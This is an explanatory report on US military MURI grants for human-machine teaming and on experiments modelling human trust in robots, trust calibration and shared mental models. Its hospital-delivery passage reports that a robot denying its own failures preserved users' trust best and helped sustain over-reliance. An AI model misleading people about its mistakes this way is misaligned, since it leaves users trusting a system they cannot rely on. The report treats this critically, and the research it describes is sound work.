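# Pentagon MURI grants on human-machine teaming and trust in autonomous systems

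## What a MURI grant is and which awards study human-machine teams

The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) is a US military programme that pays teams of university researchers to do basic research. It began in 1985, and most of its topics are in physics, chemistry, materials and engineering. A small number of its grants study how people come to trust machines that act partly on their own, how people and these machines build a common understanding of a task, and how they divide decisions. People and partly self-directing machines that depend on each other to reach a common goal are usually called a human-autonomy team. In this field, trust means a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person bears the consequences. The Defense Department, which funds this research, also writes the rules on how much human judgment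 the use of an autonomous weapon requires.

Three offices run the programme. The Navy's is the Office of Naval Research (ONR), the Army's is the Army Research Office (ARO), and the Air Force's is the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR). All three are part of the department that now calls itself the Department of War and appears in older documents as the Department of Defense.

### From topic to grant

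A MURI starts with a topic that the military chooses. Each year the three offices publish a joint call that lists topics and gives the background, an objective and some suggested lines of research for each. The Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2025) listed 22 topics, on subjects from fungal networks to hypersonic flight. The offices strongly recommend, but do not require, that interested teams first send a white paper, a short sketch of the project, for an initial evaluation. A panel then reviews the full proposals. For the 2026 round, white papers were due in May 2025 and full proposals in September, and the offices planned to start the grants in May 2026.

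An office can fund a published topic twice or not at all, and both happened in the 2021 round. The Department of Defense's list of winners, *FY2021 Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI)*, lists "no selection" for a topic on genetically modified diatoms, while a topic on cyber teams eventually produced two awards.

A typical grant is worth up to $1.5 million a year, so a full five-year award comes to about $7.5 million. Only US universities, including the military's own academies, can receive the money. Companies, government laboratories and foreign institutions may join the research but must find their own funds. One principal investigator is responsible for the whole project, and that person's university passes money on to the other universities.

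Most of these awards are legally grants, which means the government does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. The Army office can also use cooperative agreements, under which the government does expect to be involved to that degree. In practice, though, government scientists called program officers oversee the projects and help guide the research, and the offices credit the programme's success to this close management.

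MURI grants pay for basic research, which the Pentagon's financial rules define as study that seeks fundamental knowledge without a specific process or product in mind. The government places no restriction on how universities conduct or report unclassified work of this kind unless a statute, regulation or executive order requires one, according to the Office of Naval Research's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Department of Defense Multidisciplinary Research Program* (2021). Results from the grants on human-machine teams should therefore be in the open literature, where outsiders can check them. Because the work is basic research, a university team can fulfil its grant without producing anything a commander could use.

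The Department of War announced the latest round on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *Department of War Awards $150 Million to 20 University Research Teams* (2026) reports $150 million for 20 teams at 57 US academic institutions, an average of $7.5 million per team over five years. The offices received 451 white papers. A panel narrowed these to 74 full proposals and chose 20 winners, about one award for every 23 white papers.

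Competition was milder in the 2023 round, when 259 white papers led to 90 full proposals and 31 awards, or about one award for every eight white papers, according to the Department of Defense. Total funding was also larger in some earlier years. Shultz (2022), in *UC San Diego Researchers Win Big*, reported $195 million for 28 teams in the 2022 round, and the Department of Defense announced $221 million for 2024. The department had anticipated about $170 million in its call for the 2026 round.

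### The Navy's topic on human-autonomy teams

The topic that deals most directly with human-machine teams is the Office of Naval Research's Topic 24 in the fiscal 2022 call, "Systems-Level Foundations for Agile, Dynamic, and Ad Hoc Human Autonomy Teams". The office was responding to what it saw as "little agreement" among researchers on what a human-autonomy team is, how it differs from other organisations, and when it is the best way to solve a problem.

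The office also thought that much of the existing research was too narrow, because researchers had mostly watched fairly small teams perform structured tasks over short periods. Such studies cannot show how team members learn to work together over weeks or months, and they leave out the training, rehearsal, planning and later review that keep the members' understanding aligned. The "ad hoc" in the title refers to an even harder case, in which people with little training work for the first time with machines that have had little tailoring, and both have to adapt as they go.

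ONR then offered a working definition in three parts:

1. People set up a team to achieve common goals that they believe are achievable in a bounded time. The members need not all understand the goal in the same way.
2. The members specialise in different roles, and they depend strongly on one another in both directions.
3. It matters who the individual members are. Particular teammates can have their own relationships, inside a flexible hierarchy of control in which roles, responsibilities and functions change.

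The second part probably excludes the most cases. A person relies on a spam filter, but the filter has no task that depends on the person, so the two would not count as a team. On a strict reading, the third part seems to exclude a swarm of interchangeable drones under one operator. The first part is more permissive than it may look, because a machine that played its role well could qualify as a teammate without understanding the overall mission. This is somewhat at odds with the large body of research that attributes good teamwork to knowledge the members share.

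ONR presented the definition as one framework among several. It noted that the others also emphasise common goals, mutual dependence and some boundary around the team, and expect an autonomous agent to be able to hold a specialised role that its human teammates recognise. According to ONR, a teammate must at least stay out of the others' way, and ideally would also notice unplanned chances to help.

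The definition reflected a hunch that the benefit of such teams might come from the differences between people and machines, which are far greater than those among people. ONR suggested that designers should use these differences to build new kinds of organisation. It warned against the easier options of imitating an all-human team or forcing people into the rigid schemes that engineers use to coordinate groups of machines.

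The research it asked for fell into four areas:

- a general theory of when team members should communicate, how they recover when communication breaks down, and how talk between people and machines differs from talk within an all-human or all-machine team;
- computational models of how people process information and revise their mental models, the internal pictures they use to predict what a teammate will do;
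- principles for deciding when a team is the right form of organisation at all, and whether a machine makes a better teammate through general social abilities or through skill at a particular task;
- models of how a team's interactions change over time, including the effects of joint training and the rise and fall of trust.

Trust is therefore not the main subject of Topic 24, but one of several quantities that change as a human-machine team works together. Researchers could have addressed much of the topic without measuring trust.

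Laurel Riek, a roboticist at the University of California San Diego, leads the team that won $7.5 million from ONR in that round. The university's announcements do not give a topic number, but Topic 24 was the only one on ONR's list that year about teams of people and machines. The award is also as large as the topic allowed, with $1.5 million a year for five years and eight faculty researchers. Ismael, in *Mission Critical*, lists the other seven:

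- Angela Yu, also of UC San Diego
- Susan Simkins, Penn State
- Ericka Rovira, US Military Academy
- Thomas Griffiths, Princeton
- Francesco Bullo, UC Santa Barbara
- Vaibhav Srivastava, Michigan State
- Vijay Gupta, Notre Dame

Together they cover robotics, artificial intelligence, cognitive science and human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and systems. Riek may not be the only winner under the topic, because ONR and its sister offices made 28 awards on 26 topics that year, so at least one topic had more than one.

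The project has three main lines of research. The first is to model "team mental models", for example how human and robot teammates can reach a shared understanding of the task and its setting. The second is to study change over time, including how teammates calibrate and maintain trust, act jointly and share decisions. The third is to examine how coordination and team cognition affect team performance, since Ismael reports that research on human-agent teams has neglected both. The plan includes field tests of the resulting design guidelines.

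This closely follows the Navy's topic on the question of time, where the office had found earlier research weakest. However, the university's announcements describe medical emergencies and disaster response, and neither mentions weapons or combat. That choice of settings is unsurprising, because Riek had already spent more than a decade studying robots in safety-critical environments and the Navy was paying for basic research. Any lessons for military operations would still have to be adapted from these different settings.

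### The Army's topic on cyber teams

A year earlier, in the fiscal 2021 round, ARO had published a topic called "Cyber Autonomy through Robust Learning and Effective Human/Bot Teaming". The bots are machine-learning programs that help human analysts defend a computer network by filtering intrusion logs, network traffic records and suspicious files that would otherwise overwhelm the analysts. Unlike Riek's emergency rooms, this setting includes an intelligent opponent who is trying to make the team fail.

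Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin-Madison leads the first of the two awards, "Cohesive and Robust Human-Bot Cybersecurity Teams". The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Building better human-bot cybersecurity teams* describes four strands of work. The researchers want to:

- explain to analysts how the bots work, in terms that suit the analysts' task;
- build machine-learning models that hold up against attack on the kinds of data that matter in network defence, such as malware and network logs, since earlier work had concentrated on images and audio;
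- study how analysts combine information into a decision and how they picture the bots' workings;
- develop ways for the whole team to adapt as its adversaries change their methods.

In the first strand, the stated purpose of the explanations is that analysts "will trust the ML model and reduce manual effort". This differs from calibrating trust, which means matching it to what the machine can do. An explanation could serve the stated purpose by making analysts trust a bad model, which would presumably help an adversary.

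Jha's colleagues at Wisconsin are Xiaojin Zhu and Timothy Rogers. The other American members are Lujo Bauer, Matt Fredrikson and Cleotilde Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon, Kamalika Chaudhuri at UC San Diego, and Patrick McDaniel, Ahmed Abdou, Blaine Hoak and Ryan Sheatsley at Penn State. Their fields include computer security, machine learning, psychology and decision-making.

Benjamin Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne leads an Australian team that works alongside them. Its other members are Vassilis Kostakos, Toby Murray and Olga Ohrimenko at Melbourne, Dali Kaafar and Shlomo Berkovsky at Macquarie University, and Scott Brown and Ami Eidels at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales. Foreign institutions cannot take MURI money, so the Australian government funds this team through a parallel scheme, AUSMURI.

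The size of Jha's grant depends on how long it runs. The Army's release, DVIDS's *Army awards grants to seven academic teams*, describes the grants as five-year awards. ExecutiveGov, a news site on government business, gave more exact terms of $1.25 million a year for three years, with options for up to two more. Each team could therefore expect $3.75 million, subject to progress and available funds, and could receive $6.25 million if the Army used both optional years at the same rate.

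Farinaz Koushanfar of UC San Diego leads the second award, AutoCoMBOT, with partners at Northeastern University, UC Santa Barbara and the University of Michigan. The Pentagon made this award later, when it had additional money to fund four teams from the same competition. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Additional Fiscal Year 2021 University Research Funding Awards*, the four teams shared $10 million in three-year grants. An equal split would give Koushanfar's team $2.5 million, a third of what Riek's received.

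| Fiscal year | Office | Topic | Lead | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ARO | Human/bot cyber teams | Somesh Jha, Wisconsin-Madison | $3.75 million over three years; up to $6.25 million over five |
| 2021, additional | ARO | Human/bot cyber teams | Farinaz Koushanfar, UC San Diego | About $2.5 million over three years, if the four teams shared equally |
| 2022 | ONR | Human-autonomy teams | Laurel Riek, UC San Diego | $7.5 million over five years |

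### Ethics and generative AI in the 2026 call

None of the 22 topics in the 2026 call has human-machine trust in its title, but two are close to the subject. AFOSR's "Ethical Constructs and Adaptive Learning Systems" is about how to build ethical principles into machines that learn and work with people. The Office of Naval Research's joint call gives several reasons this is hard. Ethics is a social construct without a rigorous definition. Ethical theories were made for human society and may not carry over to machines, and there is evidence that people perceive ethical behaviour differently in robots than in humans. The usual methods for controlling autonomous systems may work only in trivial cases, while statistical methods would need more experiments and data than defence work can realistically supply.

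AFOSR wanted ethical codes that can vary with the context, support rapid decisions and run on compact platforms, along with ways to measure whether a machine follows them. It explicitly excluded the familiar questions of bias, fairness and transparency. It also accepted that teams might not fully validate their approach within the grant. This is a large concession, because such a method is of little use to an operator until someone has shown that it works.

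In the second topic, "Evaluation and Monitoring of Large-Scale Generative AI", ONR asked for quick and reliable tests of any pre-trained generative model. Such models are hard to grade because there is often no correct answer for comparison and the same input can produce different outputs. ONR was also concerned that if models produce solutions people cannot understand, human standards of trust may limit them, but letting models evaluate themselves might leave them without any check. Doctors can test a brain for disorders without a full theory of how brains work, and ONR asked whether a similar battery of tests could show that a model is likely to make things up.

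ONR's list of properties to test includes "trustworthiness", which it defined as giving answers that do not mislead. Trustworthiness in this sense is a property of the machine, while research on human-autonomy teams treats trust as a person's attitude, and either can exist without the other. One part of the topic does concern human-machine teams, because ONR also asks how people and AI agents should work together on the evaluation itself.

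The public announcement of the 2026 awards, as carried by Newsroom America, gives totals but not the winners' names. Either of these topics may not have received money, because the 20 awards could cover at most 20 of the 22 topics.

### Similar research outside the programme

The Pentagon also pays for work on human-machine teams by other routes, which are easily confused with MURI. The most visible is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military technology. Arizona State University's *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) describes a project very close in subject to AFOSR's ethics topic. The project will create benchmarks for how well autonomous systems handle ethically difficult military situations. But the money comes through a contract, and the University of New South Wales shares in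 it, which a MURI would not allow. In another DARPA project, Arizona State and Aptima, a company that could not receive MURI funds for the work, are building AI agents that help commanders organise teams and adapt their plans.

AFOSR has a standing programme called Trust and Influence, and the United States and Britain have supported joint university research through the Bilateral Academic Research Initiative. The labels can overlap. For example, an AFOSR initiative on trust and suspicion in cyberspace is labelled on its web page as both a MURI and a Basic Research Initiative, which is a separate type of award.

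Individual papers raise the same difficulty, because professors on a MURI team often hold several grants and may use any of them to fund published work on trust in machines. Membership of a team is therefore weak evidence that the MURI paid for a given experiment. A paper's acknowledgements, where researchers name the awards that supported the work, are much better evidence.

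## How people trust an autonomous machine, and when that trust is calibrated

The definition of trust as an attitude comes from *Trust in automation*, a review by two engineers at the University of Iowa (Lee and See, 2004). They were trying to reconcile earlier definitions. Some researchers had defined trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to be vulnerable, and others as the vulnerable position itself.

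Lee and See described a sequence in which a person's beliefs about a machine produce an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to an action. Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the action of letting the machine proceed. A machine is trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably.

How much people rely on a machine does not always match how much they trust it. For example, an operator who doubts a robot may let it carry on because they are answering a radio and have no hand free. Another operator may expect the robot to manage but step in just in case, because they are holding the joystick, have nothing else to do and can take over in a few seconds. An observer who inferred trust from these actions alone would misjudge both operators. Lee and See's model allows for such cases because it treats reliance as depending on trust and also on workload, perceived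 risk, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine.

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment in which Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped them judge how reliable the system was, but it had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

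### What calibration requires

People who trust a machine more than its abilities warrant (over-trust) can end up misusing it, while those who trust it less than its abilities warrant (under-trust) can leave a useful machine idle. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

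Trust should do more than match a machine's ability on average. Lee and See also wanted it to have high resolution, so that a large difference in ability produces a large difference in trust, and high specificity, so that a person can trust one function of a machine more than another, or trust it more at one moment than the next. *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You* (Cancro, Pan and Foulds, 2022) goes further and defines calibration as a decision about each recommendation. A supervisor who knows that a system was right in 99% of tests still doesn't know whether the present case is one of the 1% where it is wrong, or whether the case resembles the tests at all.

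Researchers have not settled on one definition of calibrated trust. Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers often confuse appropriate trust with appropriate reliance, and that one early definition of trust calibration compared a system's reliability with how much its users relied on it. Under any of these definitions, a test of calibration must measure both the machine's ability and the person's response. An experiment that shows only that trust increased cannot show that it became better calibrated. Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is: "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They thought a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes be the better choice if people could understand it well enough to know when to use it.

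### Trust as a hidden state

Trust also changes while people work. It falls after a fault and recovers with a delay, and Lee and See report that an equation that included this lag accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in one set of experiments. A robot that adapts to its supervisor's trust therefore needs a running estimate of it. Repeated questionnaires would disrupt the job, and few workplaces would accept caps that record brain activity. Many modellers instead treat trust as a hidden state, one that can't be observed directly, and infer it from what the person does. As the two operators above show, people also have other reasons for stepping in or holding back, and a model that doesn't account for them will attribute their effects to trust.

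Vaibhav Srivastava and Ericka Rovira, both members of Riek's team, work in this way. In the papers below, they and their co-authors acknowledge an ONR award, N00014-22-1-2813, and a National Science Foundation grant. They do not describe the ONR award as a MURI, and Ismael gives no number for Riek's grant. The "22" in the award number and the overlap in people make it likely that the two are the same, but it is certain only that the results come from members of a funded team.

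### A robot that asks for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated mobile manipulator, a wheeled robot with an arm and gripper, as it picked objects off grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either made an attempt by itself or asked the student to steer the arm with a joystick. The student could interrupt an attempt and take over. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts at easy objects and 75% at hard ones, where an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path.

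The team earned 3 points when the robot succeeded alone and 1 point when it asked for help. The team earned nothing for an interruption and lost 4 points for a failure.

The researchers described the students with an input-output hidden Markov model. In such a model a hidden state changes from one trial to the next, with probabilities that depend on its present value and on outside events, and the state in turn affects an action that the researchers can see. Here the hidden state is trust, T, which is either high or low. The model consists of a starting probability and two sets of further probabilities:

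- P(Tₜ₊₁ | Tₜ, Eₜ₊₁, Cₜ, aₜ) describes how trust changes in trial t, given the trust before it, the student's experience E (reliable or faulty), the difficulty C and the robot's action a.
- P(oₜ | Tₜ, Cₜ, aₜ) describes the student's own action o, which is to rely on the robot or to intervene.

To estimate these numbers, the researchers recruited 39 first- and second-year students and dropped six for inattention or not following instructions. The other 33 each completed 71 trials, in which the robot asked for help at random.

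Students let the robot proceed with easy objects with probability 1 when trust was high and 0.97 when it was low. With hard objects, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.43. Even students with low trust therefore relied on the robot almost every time when the task was easy, so nearly all the behavioural evidence about trust comes from the hard trials.

When trust was low, a success with a hard object restored it with probability 0.64, while a success with an easy one did not restore it. When trust was high, a failure turned it low with probability 0.71 if the object was easy and 0.33 if it was hard. Students seem to have judged the robot against what they thought it should be able to do.

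Mangalindan and colleagues highlight their estimate that asking for help with a hard object can raise trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The estimated chance that a request turns low trust into high is 0.13, with a standard error of 0.17, so there may be no effect. The estimated chance is almost the same, 0.12, after the robot tries a hard object and fails. There is better evidence that asking does not lower trust. In the fitted model, high trust always stayed high after a request, but stayed high only two times in three after a failure with a hard object.

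The researchers then used the model to decide when the robot should ask. They treated the decision as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. The state S consists of trust (T), experience (E) and difficulty (C). The robot cannot observe T, so it tracks b, its estimate of the probability that trust is high. It chooses the action with the highest expected score over the present and future trials, with each trial counting 0.99 times as much as the one before.

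As an invented example of a single step, suppose that b is 0.8 and that the person interrupts an attempt with probability 0.1 if trust is high and 0.5 if it is low. An uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.7 on average, an interruption loses 0.5, and asking for help is worth 0.4.

1. The chance of an interruption is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18.
2. An attempt is worth 0.82 × 0.7 − 0.18 × 0.5, or about 0.48. This beats 0.4, so the robot makes the attempt.
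3. The person interrupts. By Bayes' rule, the belief that trust is high falls to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.
4. The chance of another interruption is now about 0.32, and an attempt is worth about 0.31. The robot asks for help.

This leaves out changes in trust and the value of future rewards, which the full method includes. The published formula also handles an interruption differently, counting it as a faulty experience and shifting the belief by the estimated chances that trust rises or falls.

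Under the resulting policy, the robot always attempts easy objects and attempts hard ones only if the belief b is above about 0.73. With the published estimates, an interruption on a hard object would lower b from 0.8 to 0.56. The robot would then have to ask for help with four hard objects before b rose above the threshold again, because successes with easy objects do not raise b. This recovery depends entirely on the uncertain figure of 0.13. If the true figure were zero and the designers used it in the formula, the robot would ask for help with every later hard object.

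To test the policy, the researchers recruited 20 new participants and kept the data from 18. Each worked with the trust-aware robot and a baseline robot whose policy ignored trust, in random order. Each block had 20 easy and 20 hard objects. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline (p = 0.0007).

That is a large gain, but it is difficult to interpret because the baseline robot never asked for help. The researchers chose this baseline because they estimated that attempting a hard object was worth 1.02 points on average, against 1 point for asking. By the same estimates, a robot that asked for help with every hard object, regardless of trust, would score about 76. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of tracking trust from the benefit of asking for help at all. A robot that asked as often as the trust-tracking robot, but at random moments,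 would have been a more informative comparison.

The researchers checked whether their model's hidden state corresponds to trust. In the first experiment, students rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each shelf, and the model's median estimate rose with the rating along an S-shaped curve. However, no student gave a rating below 3, so the model's "low trust" may be closer to lukewarm trust than to distrust.

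### Adding a second task

Supervisors usually have other work to do, so Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave students a second task. While the robot collected objects, the students had to keep a cursor inside a moving ball on an adjacent screen. Eleven students completed 60 trials each and rated their trust after each trial.

This time trust is a number instead of a choice between high and low, and it follows a linear equation:

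Tₜ₊₁ = 0.92 Tₜ + B uₜ + noise

The term u records which of seven events happened in the trial, and B gives the effect of each event on trust. A success adds 0.76 to trust if the object is easy and 0.78 if it is hard. A failure subtracts 0.38 or 0.43, and an interruption subtracts 0.12. A request for help adds 0.26 with an easy object and 0.52 with a hard one.

Mangalindan and Srivastava again conclude that asking can repair and increase trust. But the factor of 0.92 means trust also loses 8% of its value in every trial. A request over a hard object raises trust by a net 0.12 at a rating of 5, but slightly lowers it at a rating of 7, which is close to the students' average. On these estimates, asking raises trust only when trust is below 6.5.

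A similar equation describes the student's engagement with the ball-tracking task, G, on a scale from 0 to 10. Trust and engagement together give the chance that the student lets the robot proceed with a hard object:

P(rely) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20 T + 0.40 G − 2.7)))

A point of engagement thus counts twice as much as a point of trust. Of the two operators from the start of this section, the distrustful but busy student (T = 2, G = 9) would rely on the robot 79% of the time, and the trusting student with attention to spare (T = 8, G = 4) only 62%. The students interrupted less often than those in an earlier version of the experiment without the second task, at a rate of 0.095 against 0.173. They did not necessarily trust the robot more. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures in reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught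 almost all of them.

Mangalindan and Srivastava used model predictive control to make the robot's decisions. Before each object, the robot calculates the best plan for the next five trials, carries out only the first step, and then plans again with new information. It does not see the students' ratings, so it estimates trust and engagement with a particle filter, which keeps many guesses and favours those that fit the latest behaviour. The robot again attempts every easy object. With hard objects, it asks for help whenever engagement is below 5, and otherwise asks only if trust is too low. The level of trust required for an attempt falls as the person becomes more engaged in the other task.

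Only five people took part in the evaluation. Their median score was 65.75 with this policy and 57 with a "greedy" robot that attempted everything, and they interrupted 16 times instead of 23. The researchers reported no significance test, and five people are too few for a convincing one. Most but not all of them scored higher with the new policy, and even if all five had, a two-sided test that counts how many people improved would give p = 0.06. Interruptions may also have fallen partly because a robot that asks for help makes fewer attempts for anyone to interrupt.

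### Whether higher trust is better trust

In the first of these evaluations, participants filled in a trust survey before the experiment and after working with each robot. The average score was 44 at the start, 44.9 after the baseline policy and 50.7 after the trust-aware policy. The difference between the two policies is statistically significant (p = 0.034), but the rise from the starting score to the trust-aware score is not quite significant (p = 0.055).

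This shows that people trusted the robot more, but not that their trust was better calibrated, because the policy affected when the robot asked for help, not how well its arm worked. Survey respondents estimated what percentage of the time the robot would "function successfully" or "have errors". The researchers had set the true rates themselves, so they could have roughly checked calibration by comparing the two, but they reported only the combined survey score.

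Some of the added trust may have been misplaced. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that people see a robot that asks for help as cautious. But every attempt at a hard object had the same 25% chance of failure, and the robot chose which hard objects to ask for help with based on its estimate of the person's trust. Anyone who took a request as a sign that one hard object was riskier than another would have been mistaken.

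The modellers' best defence is that the team also performed better, and in this task it is a good one. Letting the robot attempt a hard object earned 1.25 points on average, compared with zero for interrupting it, so participants who could not predict a failure were right not to interrupt. More reliance was therefore an improvement, regardless of how trust changed. But if a failure had lost the team more than 9 points instead of 4, interrupting would have been the better choice on average.

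The same group later ran an experiment in which the scoring favoured the person. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people online to imagine a hospital where robots deliver medicine. In each of 60 trials, the participant either sent a robot off alone or steered it by hand. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, and after a failure it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial that it had made a mistake. The researchers used the choices of 16 participants to estimate how trust responded to each message.

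| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |

With so few participants and no margins of error, the ranking of the messages is uncertain. If the ranking holds, denial preserved trust best, although it does not make the robot more reliable. The researchers advise against denial when the robot was at fault.

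A more serious problem is that participants with high trust relied on the robot more than the scoring justified. A successful delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, so sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it by hand earned a certain 30. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending, yet these participants sent it on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. Leaving aside the effort of steering, which the score does not count, a message that kept their trust high helped sustain this over-reliance. Most of them had begun with low trust, which was better calibrated.

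Webb and Hunt (2026), roboticists at the University of Bristol with British research funding, think the field has concentrated too much on repairing trust after something goes wrong. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, they instead want trust to be sufficient for the task, which they call "satisficing". The trust a team needs varies with the job. A slow rover that maps an empty building needs little, while an unreliable drone near civilians needs a lot. A team can reach sufficient trust by raising it, by lowering it when the robot is poorly suited to the task, or by giving a person more control so that the task demands less trust. In the hospital experiment, the last option would mean steering the robot by hand instead of rewording the excuse.

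Aiming for sufficient trust is more sensible than aiming for maximum trust, though it is still mostly a proposal. Its experimental support includes a study of 22 people, in which changes in trust correlated with how closely a person's movements matched those of the robot they used most. But someone who badly overrates a robot also has sufficient trust to work with it. Dampening trust is meant for that case, but it requires estimates of both the person's trust and what the robot can do in the present situation. Srivastava's group could supply the robot's success rates because they had chosen them, whereas a team in a collapsed building would have to estimate them as it worked.

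## Shared mental models and the division of decisions

The robots in the trust experiments continually estimated one or two facts about their supervisor. Teamwork usually takes more, because each member has to anticipate what the others know, need and are about to do. Psychologists explain this ability with mental models, which are people's internal pictures of how something works, used to explain it and predict what it will do. Narayanan and Feigh, in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, credit the original description to Johnson-Laird, who thought people understand the world by building working models of it in their minds.

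Team members have a shared mental model when their knowledge of the task and of one another is similar enough for them to predict each other's needs and actions. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) divides the shared mental model into a task model, which covers goals and processes, and a team model, which covers roles and expectations.

A team can have one of the two parts without the other. Suppose a medic and a search robot are working in a damaged building. The robot has scanned the east wing, and its map shows a blocked corridor. The medic came in from the west and has marked the locations of three casualties on a paper floor plan. Their maps barely overlap, but the medic knows that the robot will search the next unexplored room and report back, and the robot's software correctly predicts that the medic will stay with each casualty until that person is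 stable.

The medic and the robot share most of a team model but little of a task model, which may be enough. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) argues that members of a team can know different things and even disagree, as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. The medic doesn't need the robot's map if they know the robot has it and can ask for it. Psychologists call this knowledge of who knows what transactive memory.

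The difference between the maps starts to matter when a decision depends on the missing information, as when the medic calls a stretcher crew through the east corridor. Until then, both parties can predict each other correctly despite the difference. Whether the pair share a model therefore depends on which decision comes next.

Similar models can also be wrong. If the medic and the robot both relied on the old floor plan, they would have matching maps and would both send the crew into the rubble.

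### Knowledge in the communication

Interactive team cognition, a theory that the psychologist Nancy Cooke and her colleagues set out in 2013, locates a team's knowledge in how its members communicate and coordinate, so its researchers don't compare the members' mental models. A researcher using this theory would ignore the two maps and study the radio log to find out whether the robot reported the blocked corridor before the medic called the crew, whether the medic then changed the route, and how long the pair took to recover when the signal dropped.

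This approach is attractive for teams that include machines because nobody has to decide what a robot believes. A pair with different maps who exchange the right message in time also scores better than it would under the other theory. The approach is weaker when the radio fails, because there are no messages to log and the pair can carry on only if each can predict what the other will do. The two theories seem to measure different strengths, and a team in a collapsed building would want both strengths.

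### What a machine's half could be

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research distinguish between human mental models, machine representations and the observable compatibility of what people and machines do. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the representations it maintains and the actions it produces. In this sense, the robot has its half of a shared model if its software represents what the medic knows and intends, keeps that representation up to date and acts on it.

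Kolb and Feigh (2024), in *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams*, built the first two of these three parts, with money from Amazon. Their method has two steps:

O′ₜ = Φ(Oₜ, R)

βₜ = B(O′ₜ, βₜ₋₁)

O is everything observable at time t, and R is the region one team member can see. The function Φ keeps only the observations inside that region. The function B uses them to update β, the member's beliefs about the scene.

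The robot runs this procedure twice. It first filters the world through its own field of view to update its own beliefs, then filters those beliefs through the person's field of view to estimate what the person believes. In the damaged building, the robot would update its map from its camera and then work out which parts of that map the medic must have seen.

Mistakes carry over from the first pass to the second. In one of Kolb and Feigh's examples, the person puts down a plate where the robot can't see it. The robot's beliefs still place the plate in the person's hand, and so does its estimate of the person's beliefs. A more basic limit is that the estimate draws only on what the robot has registered, so it can't include the casualties that appear only on the medic's plan. To handle that case, the software would need a way to represent that the medic knows something the robot does not.

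Kolb and Feigh tested the method in a video game in which a person and a robot cook soup together but cannot communicate. Every 30 seconds the game paused and the person answered two multiple-choice questions about the kitchen or the state of the task. The researchers compared these answers with predictions from handwritten logical rules and from a large language model. Both sets of predictions agreed moderately with people's answers, and the language model did about as well as the rules.

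They had expected the rules to do much worse when the robot could see only part of the kitchen, but performance held up. The game probably helped, because the robot started with a complete and correct picture of the kitchen, no new ingredients appeared, and it could always see where its teammate was. A rescue robot would have none of these advantages. The robot in the game also didn't use its predictions to plan its moves, so the experiment didn't test whether doing so would improve the teamwork.

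*Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs* (2023) studies a simulated search and rescue task with several people. Its model has a separate variable for each person's beliefs and another for the team's shared mental model, so that an AI agent could notice when someone holds a false belief and step in. In the medic's case, such an agent should warn about the corridor but leave most of the other differences between the maps uncorrected, because correcting them all would take up the medic's time without changing what they do.

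### The Navy-funded team's escape rooms

Laurel Riek's group at UC San Diego has studied how people react when a robot takes the initiative. *Taking Initiative in Human-Robot Action Teams* (Jamshad, Haripriyan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the experiment. Its co-authors include Riek and Susan Simkins, both members of the team that won the 2022 ONR award. In *Human-Robot Action Teams* (2024), a master's thesis on the same experiment, Haripriyan thanks ONR for making the research possible but gives no award number. Members of the funded team therefore produced these results with Navy money, but the results are not confirmed as MURI work.

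Five three-person groups each tried to solve two escape rooms with Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm. In one room they acted as an emergency medical team treating a mannequin, and in the other they cleaned up a pretend chemical spill. Each room had three tasks and a 20-minute limit. The robot was passive in one room, helping only when someone asked, and proactive in the other, where it also spoke up or acted when it could move the task along.

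One group solved both rooms and the other four solved one each, so the groups succeeded in six of ten attempts. *Analysis of Social Signals in Human-Robot Action Teams* (Ramaraj, Haripriyan and colleagues, 2024) does not report how many of these successes came with the proactive robot and how many with the passive one. With only five groups, a difference would have meant little. The researchers focused on what people did and annotated the videos second by second.

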